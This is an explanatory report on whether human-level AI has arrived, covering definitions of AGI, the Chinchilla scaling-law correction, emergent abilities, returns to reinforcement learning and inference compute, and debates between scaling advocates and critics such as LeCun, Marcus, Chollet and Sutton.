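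Even OpenAI's own definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, was only partly tested. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test based on professional work. That is far above earlier models' scores, but it doesn't show that Astra outperforms the people who do those jobs.

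### Nobody masters everything

A more careful case that human-level AI is already here came out seven months before Astra. In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that critics hold machines to a standard that no person meets. A brilliant chemist may speak only one language and play chess badly, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. Since people can have general intelligence without being perfect or mastering every domain, it is inconsistent to require either of machines. Chen and colleagues think general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, and that existing language models have both.

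Some researchers put the date earlier. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and he and Peter Norvig had made a similar argument in 2023. He thinks predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that other abilities come with it. In people, though, language is a separate ability, and some patients who lose it to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

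Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has the kind of doubts that Chen and colleagues were trying to answer. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident people could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

The first half of that reply is open to Chen and colleagues' objection, since no person has all human cognitive abilities either. The second half is much stronger. People differ in whether they know chemistry or Portuguese, but nearly all of them can count the mugs in a picture and remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday. A system that lacks abilities almost everyone has therefore cannot be defended on the grounds that nobody masters every domain. Legg's definition of AGI targets these shared abilities, since it is about what people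 can typically do.

Those who side with Chen and colleagues can reply that a person can lose part of the core and still be generally intelligent. The patient known as H.M., who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still reasoned, conversed and did well on intelligence tests. By that standard, weak long-term memory doesn't disqualify a model. But H.M. needed care for the rest of his life, so an employer who hears that AI has "human-level intelligence" might reasonably expect more.

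Marcus's objections are mainly about reliability and unfamiliar situations. His tasks rule out invented cases and bugs, and they use new films and novels whose reviews the system hasn't read. According to AGI Society, he referred to the same tasks in his response to Huang. He was warmer about Astra itself. In remarks that a forum user reproduces in *On Progress Toward AGI* (gleem), Marcus calls it pretty impressive, cites reports of "a genuine advance" and says he feels vindicated that it builds explicit symbolic models of the world, which he had recommended for years.

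The objection that current systems handle unfamiliar situations badly is weaker than it was in February. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test this ability, and Astra completes its games in fewer moves than the typical successful person. The objection that current systems are unreliable is harder to dismiss, though people also get easy questions wrong more often than one might expect. It is now strongest for long, loosely specified work, where a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

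### Facts, definitions and a vague border

Several of these disputes are factual, and experiments could settle them. One is over Walsh's prediction. *Humanity's First Exam* already comes close to confirming it, since Astra fails some questions that most people find easy, although the people tested were not eight-year-olds. Experiments could also show whether Astra can explore Montezuma's 24 rooms and whether it would beat professionals across a representative sample of paid work.

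In other cases, more testing can't settle the dispute, because both sides could accept every result and still disagree. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and wouldn't have to read the entire internet. Agüera y Arcas presumably knows how much text these models read, but he doesn't think it disqualifies them. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools.

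Creativity falls in between. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first claim is a factual report about his own work, though many people could not do what he does. The second can't be tested until someone defines that spark.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has observed that a destination's vague borders matter more as one gets closer to it. A driver 500 kilometres from London can say how far away it is without deciding whether Croydon is part of it. At Croydon, the answer depends almost entirely on that decision. Similarly, when two forecasters expected AGI in about fifty years, it mattered little if they meant slightly different things by it.

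The answer depends on how human-level generality is defined, and recent forecasts don't share a definition. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts from the same year. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that exceeds top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel answered before Astra's release and might choose an earlier date today, but much of the 23-year gap probably comes from LEAP's demanding definition, which few working people would meet.

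A vague definition of AGI can also cause commercial problems. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made some terms depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, so the two companies needed to know what counted as AGI. Brockman could call AGI a spiritual concept in September partly because the contract no longer depended on it.

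## What does scaling improve, and how predictably?

Any forecast of human-level AI, whatever the definition, depends partly on a guess about what more computing will buy. Scaling means increasing a model's size, data or computation while keeping the basic method. Developers can do this in three places:

- **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text.
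- **Reinforcement learning:** the pretrained model attempts tasks, and training makes whatever worked more likely. Most of these tasks are in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.
- **Answering:** the finished model reasons for longer or makes several attempts before it replies.

A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, but someone has to pay for extra reasoning with every answer.

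### The pretraining law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and computation grow. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of several hundred training runs at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token on average. A loss of 1.95 is about what a model would get if it always gave equal probability to seven tokens, one of which was correct. N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

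E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She ordered a", for example. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink as model size and data grow. With α at 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut the size term by a factor of 2.2.

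Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and found that these constants fitted it badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

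The table applies both sets to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.97** |
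| Predicted loss with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but have different implications for how to improve it. With the original constants, limited data adds twice as much to the loss as limited model size, while with the corrected ones the two add about the same amount. The predictions also differ for larger models. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes about 100 times the computation. The original constants predict a loss of 1.81 for that model, slightly below the lowest loss any model can reach under the corrected constants.

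The correction also changes the best size for a model. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to learn from less text. For the 5.76 × 10^23 operations DeepMind used to train an earlier model, Gopher, the original constants as printed give a best size of about 32 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 40 billion from the same fit, and the difference is due to rounding. The corrected constants give about 72 billion, very close to Chinchilla's actual size.

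Kaplan's group had recommended using most of any extra computation to train a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann's group recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. The two groups disagreed partly because they counted parameters differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a study in which counting the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers raised the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

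Hoffmann's recommendation to increase model size and training data together still holds after the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) remeasured the points in the original chart and reached the same recommendation, but with more than 40 times the uncertainty that Hoffmann's group had reported. Many developers now train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

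The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from another collection of web pages and got an unavoidable loss of about 1.87. Hoffmann's version covers only text that the model sees once, as *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) points out.

### Why a lower loss doesn't reveal which tasks a model can do

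Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10% to 90%. The model has practically learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times the data would lower the loss by 400 times as much, and that drop wouldn't show whether the model had improved at arithmetic.

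Developers want to predict test scores directly, but small models often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability "emergent" if only larger models have it, and noted that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the small models' results. This was worrying because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

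Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Most of the reported cases relied on all-or-nothing scoring, such as requiring an answer to match the key exactly. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic became gradual improvements.

If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. If the error rate per step halves three times from 10%, the completion rate rises from 0.5% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%. Accuracy on each step improves steadily, but a chart of completed tasks looks as if the ability appeared suddenly.

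Schaeffer's group is right that a jump in the score needn't mean a jump inside the model. But for an employer who needs all 50 steps completed, a few halvings of the error rate still turn a useless system into a useful one. It's also much easier to find a gradual measure after a jump than before it. If a model completes 0.5% of such tasks, a test with 100 of them has about a 60% chance of recording no successes, so the developer may not know there is anything to extrapolate.

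*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) avoids some of this by gradually making a test easier, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. The paper tested Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10^22 operations scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

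Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. The group could therefore fit one curve to both and use it to predict scores without help. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations, the curve predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three tests, the method reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

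This is good evidence that small models can improve at a task long before their scores show it. It supports Schaeffer's side of the argument, though only for mathematics and exam questions. The method also requires an existing test and, for most kinds of hint, written solutions, so developers can't use it to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

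Reinforcement learning has a different kind of curve, with a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how the results depend on computation. They fitted

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computation)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain. The paper's best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on a set of mathematics problems. A hypothetical model with that ceiling, a starting score of 25%, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours would score 43% after 4,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 8,000 and 59% after 16,000. Continuing to 100,000 GPU-hours would add only 2 more points.

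When the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. But the ceiling depends on the model, dataset and recipe, so it isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning to beat a smaller model's final score.

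Computation for reinforcement learning has grown very quickly, partly because it started so small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pretraining computation. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's level would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the computation of pretraining, so growth at that rate soon becomes expensive.

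According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a pretrained model new strategies or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Either way, reinforcement learning depends on the abilities the model starts with. The method that Khatri and colleagues use compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success. *CoScale-RL* (2026) first trains the model on worked solutions to the problems it can't solve, then starts reinforcement learning on those problems once it sometimes succeeds.

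Khatri and colleagues measured progress mainly on 1,000 problems held back from the training set. Scores also rose on AIME, a separate mathematics competition, so the models had learned more than the practice problems. But when the group trained on small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-back problems kept rising. If gains can fail to carry over from one set of mathematics problems to another, we can't assume they carry over to legal advice or research planning.

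There is much less evidence about tasks without automatic checks. METR's staff gave newer models better grades for designing AI evaluations, but those models also had more pretraining, different data and probably some training on human or AI judgements, so nobody can tell from the grades how much practice on mathematics and code contributed. A convincing test would be to give copies of one pretrained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone, then have experts grade their work on other tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

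### Returns to computation while answering

Longer reasoning can produce large gains without changing the model. *CoScale-RL* describes an early method in which the software adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish, which makes it continue. Current models have settings for reasoning effort instead.

The gains from extra reasoning depend heavily on the task. On *Humanity's First Exam*, it helped Gemini 4 Carbon far more with mathematics and rule-following than with vision. The gains can also be small relative to the added computation. In 2024, a 172-fold increase in computation raised o3's score on the first ARC puzzles by only about 1.6 points per doubling.

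The other way to use more compute is to make many attempts and keep the best. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of at least one correct answer. This works very well for formal proofs, because a program can pick out a correct one. Without such a program, the user must work out which of the 50 answers is right. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

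In practice, a model's repeated attempts at a question aren't independent, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost nothing from extra tries on *Humanity's First Exam*. Extra attempts help most when failures are random and success is easy to recognize. Both conditions are more common in mathematics and programming than in most office work.

### How much of the progress is scale?

A chart of benchmark scores over time can't isolate the effect of scaling, because developers change their methods too. A 2026 model usually used more training computation than a 2024 one, but it also has better data, a different training recipe, more reinforcement learning and better software around it.

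Changing only the test software, or harness, can change a result. When METR replaced the system that runs its time-horizon tests, it ran some models on the same tasks in both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of that was noise, and on METR's enlarged set of tasks, each of the three models it compared did almost equally well in both versions. The harness matters far more in other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3.

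Ho and colleagues tried to separate training computation from everything else. They used the original scale of their capability index, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the return to computation and b is the quality of the method. Computation and methods usually improve together, so the group estimated k from sets of models that differed in size but used the same method. Only three sets, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

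With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with about one-sixth of the computation needed the year before (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6). The leading models' total gain was about 0.55 a year, so on these figures a little over half of the progress came from better methods. The rest would have required training computation to grow more than fourfold each year.

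That division is very uncertain. The computation needed falls by a factor of 4 a year when estimated from the LLaMA 2 models, but by a factor of 20 when estimated from the LLaMA 3.1 models. Across the three families, the plausible range is from 1 (no improvement in methods) to 50. The calculation also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

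Calling b "algorithmic progress" is also generous, because b includes anything that raises scores without adding training computation, such as cleaner data, longer reasoning at answer time or practice on questions like those in the benchmarks. Some of these involve scaling something other than training computation. If a model scores higher because it reasons for ten times as long, this calculation would count the gain as algorithmic progress.

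### Anthropic's faster progress

Separating the contributions of scale and methods to AI progress became more pressing in November 2026, when METR, an outside group, found signs that AI was speeding up its own development. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models.

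METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

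The speed-up looks fairly solid, but its cause is uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't responsible. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

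Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of that acceleration below 50%. The argument concerns the computation researchers use for experiments, not the computation used to train finished models. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy them more computing. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. METR excludes training computation, but this doesn't account for the effect of research computation. Still, if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for some of that effect too.

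Large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than help from AI, may explain the faster pace of Anthropic's models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later.

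It is hard to decide between these accounts using only the scores of public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that those scores could fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The internal models don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change. The next year of scores should help to distinguish the remaining explanations. If Anthropic had a one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, progress should speed up further as each model helps to build the next one faster.

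## Do the remaining gaps need methods other than scaling?

OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, introduced in 2024, by adding large-scale reinforcement learning to the older method of predicting text. People can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether scaling produced it, because some call the added training scaling and others call it a new method. Much of the argument over whether "scaling alone" will lead to AGI also depends on what counts as scaling.

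### What "scaling alone" can mean

In its narrowest sense, scaling alone means making the same method larger. DeepMind's Gato paper came close to this view in claiming that developers could get a broadly capable agent "by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of systems built from AI agents, quotes that line as the view to correct.

In a looser sense, scaling includes ordinary engineering around the larger model, such as search tools, memory files and software that divides a job among several copies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, count this "scaffolding" as part of what supporters of scaling believe in. Supporters of agents would build much the same thing, but *Position* treats agents as the alternative to scaling, on the grounds that enlarging a single model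 brings shrinking gains.

In its broadest sense, scaling covers any progress that comes from more computation, including new algorithms that use it. The table shows how much the answer depends on which sense is used.

| Change to an AI system | Same method, larger | Larger models plus engineering | Anything driven by computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten times the parameters and text | yes | yes | yes |
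| a file of notes that the model can search | no | yes | yes |
| reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | no | arguable | yes |
| a network that runs some of its layers twice | no | arguable | yes |
| a new algorithm that keeps updating the weights during use | no | no | yes, if more computation improves it |

Genewein and colleagues treat post-training, longer reasoning and scaffolding as part of today's paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for a sharp break with it, and warn that forecasts beyond such a break are nearly uninformative because nobody knows how much data or compute the new method would need.

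LeCun's best-known objection is to the narrow version. In early 2025, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). But the heads of AI companies rarely defend that version. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* reports that Hassabis has described scaling as half of his company's effort. It also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying "it's hard to know what we need." LeCun and Hassabis both expect new ideas to matter, but they disagree about how much of the present method will remain.

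### Why scaling might be enough

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the classic argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. The chess programs of the 1990s won by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook programs that contained expert knowledge of words and speech sounds.

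He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Built-in knowledge helps right away, so a researcher who thinks of computing power as fixed will prefer it, but its gains level off, while search and learning keep improving as computing power grows.

People often cite the essay in support of larger language models, but it supports scaling only in the broad sense. Researchers had to invent the methods that won in speech recognition and Go before they could scale them. Sutton also wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing does not clearly meet that standard.

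In 2020, after the release of GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern took this as support for an old idea, that simple learning algorithms produce intelligence when they have enough varied experience and a big enough network.

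The proposed mechanism is that memorizing and understanding compete inside the network. A network trained on a few hundred sums can memorize the answers using little capacity, but memorizing the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers would take far more capacity than learning to add. With enough examples, the general procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the data. Gwern cites a similar pattern in video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new levels.

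This is a good reason to expect broad skills from broad data, but a weaker reason to expect an ability that the training never requires, such as remembering a conversation from last week.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. According to Sarma and colleagues, he reasons that models that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation. His forecast relies on AI improving the methods as well as on larger training runs.

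High costs and a shortage of data could stop the narrow version even if it works in principle. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025), updated in October 2026, argues that spending on computing and research can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2026 and 2032, developers will use up the high-quality public text written by people. A forum essay, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, estimates that continuing the trend in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year, for only a modest gain. Better algorithms and chips would lower that figure, but relying on better algorithms goes beyond the narrow version.

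### What the critics think is missing

LeCun proposes giving AI systems a world model, which lets them predict the results of possible actions and compare plans before acting. He thinks predicting the next word is a poor way to learn this, partly because text leaves out much of what happens in the physical world. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observation and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. When a glass falls off a table, for example, it is useful to predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land. If LeCun is right, language models of any size will remain poor at planning and physical tasks.

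In talks in 2023 he added that small errors at each token compound, so a model should almost always go wrong in a long answer. Later evidence counts against this argument. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Astra kept a single agent's work coherent over billions of tokens. Even at one error per million tokens, a run that long would almost certainly contain errors, so the model must be recovering from them.

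LeCun has not changed his mind about language models, judging by his remarks in Davos in January 2026. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. *The case for AGI by 2030* presents his estimate of "several years" as a concession to the optimists, which overstates how much he conceded.

Marcus thinks neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. The rule "if x is the parent of y, then y is the child of x" works for any two names. A network that learns from examples may apply it correctly to a famous family but not to an obscure one. On this view, reasoning should stay unreliable outside the training data until developers add symbolic machinery.

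Marcus took Astra's programs for modelling the rules of games as vindication, and they do fit part of that prediction. But the model learned to write the programs itself, and researchers did not have to build in each game's rules. That is closer to what Sutton recommended in 2019.

Chollet thinks the missing method is searching for new programs while the system works on a problem. If a puzzle needs five steps and each has 20 possible operations, trying every combination means testing 3.2 million programs. If a trained network can narrow each step to three likely operations, only 243 remain. If Chollet is right, a model that only retrieves patterns it learned in training will fail on problems that require a new combination.

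GPT-4o's score of 5% on the first ARC puzzles in 2024 was consistent with this. The reasoning models that later solved them try out and revise ideas before they answer. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that o3 was in effect searching for programs written in ordinary language. So he was wrong if he meant that language models could not solve the puzzles, but largely right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough. It is unclear whether he has softened his view. *AGI Forecasting*, an unsigned newsletter, quotes him as saying, around the time ARC-AGI-3 was announced, that the focus on scaling language models may have delayed AGI by five to ten years.

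### Learning on the job

Sutton himself objects that language models learn from people instead of from the consequences of their own actions. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called them a dead end. He has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. They therefore call synthetic data, which models generate for training, "a big mistake". Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

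This is less of a reversal than it looks, since *The Bitter Lesson* already warned against building human discoveries into AI systems. Sutton's position implies that agents learning from experience will overtake models trained mainly on human text. That hasn't happened yet, though reinforcement learning, which he helped invent, is responsible for much of the recent progress in language models.

Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, restated the argument in a more testable form. He said models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they become. A larger model may know more on its first day at a company, but if its weights are fixed, its work there won't change them. Patel's claim would be wrong if a developer enlarged today's models, kept the weights fixed between releases and still got an assistant that improved over months as a good employee does.

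Patel does not accept the rest of Sutton's case. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argues that imitating people and learning from rewards complement each other. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had compared pretraining text to fossil fuel because its supply is limited. Patel extends the comparison, arguing that burning coal did not lead civilization to a dead end, even though coal runs out. Human text could likewise get a model to the point where it can learn from experience.

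Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He thought models generalize far worse than people and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. His prediction would be wrong if the next large gains came from larger training runs using the same methods, but outsiders would need to know those methods to check.

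### What researchers expect

In the best-known survey on scaling, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The wording covers all current approaches, not just language models, but doesn't specify how much a method can change before it no longer counts as current. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and a little over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, while 31% answered those about robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% figure comes from about 150 to 260 people.

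Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques would need to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. It is unclear how they would classify a language model that writes and runs its own code.

Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Nobody appears to have repeated the AAAI question since Astra's release.

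The LEAP survey of experts and forecasters is more recent, but its questions are about dates and results. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the April and May 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the panel's demanding definition. If that happens, the panel's median date for it is 2050, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes in 2039 or earlier.

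The same experts expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. If the 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizon has, it is now about 12 hours.

The panel also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Many of those who gave low forecasts argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of such work. Within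 about a year, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

These misses are a reason to discount experts' confidence about what AI can't do. They are less relevant to the AAAI question, because a respondent could expect rapid progress and think it would require new methods.

### Which predicted limits fell

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel's 2025 report said that current systems plan poorly over the long term, do not learn continually, lack structured memory of past events, and have gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. The GPT-3-era essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that models' abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would yield little.

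| Predicted limit | Position in late 2026 | What the best systems added |
|---|---|---|
| weak abstract reasoning | gone in mathematics, now one of AI's strongest fields | reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| no learning of unfamiliar tasks on the spot | gone for short games with fixed rules | reasoning training, newer models, a harness that keeps past reasoning |
| poor long-term planning | much reduced for software, still a problem where feedback is slow | newer models, reinforcement learning, agent software |
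| no continual learning or lasting memory | still there, with notes as a workaround | engineering only |
| poor grasp of the physical world | partly still there, especially for soft objects | pretrained robot controllers and probably robot training |

The essay's prediction about reasoning looks badly wrong, but it was about larger versions of GPT-3. The models that became good at mathematics had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the essay could still be right about pretraining alone.

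Memory is the clearest example of a limit that scaling has not removed. Astra's coding software now keeps notes from one context window (the text a model can take in at once) to the next, and lets the model search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI introduced this because repeated summaries lose information, such as why an earlier fix failed. These features are useful, but they don't change the model's weights.

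Reliability has improved but is still a problem. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) discusses a paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that users encounter errors where they most need help. Suppose an AI reads 99% of routine contract clauses correctly but only 75% of unusual ones, and one clause in six is unusual. Its average accuracy is 95%, but a lawyer who consults it only about unusual clauses will find it wrong one time in four. According to the commentary, scaling does not cure such unpredictable errors. Larger models do make fewer of them, though, and whether the errors ever become rare enough depends on the job.

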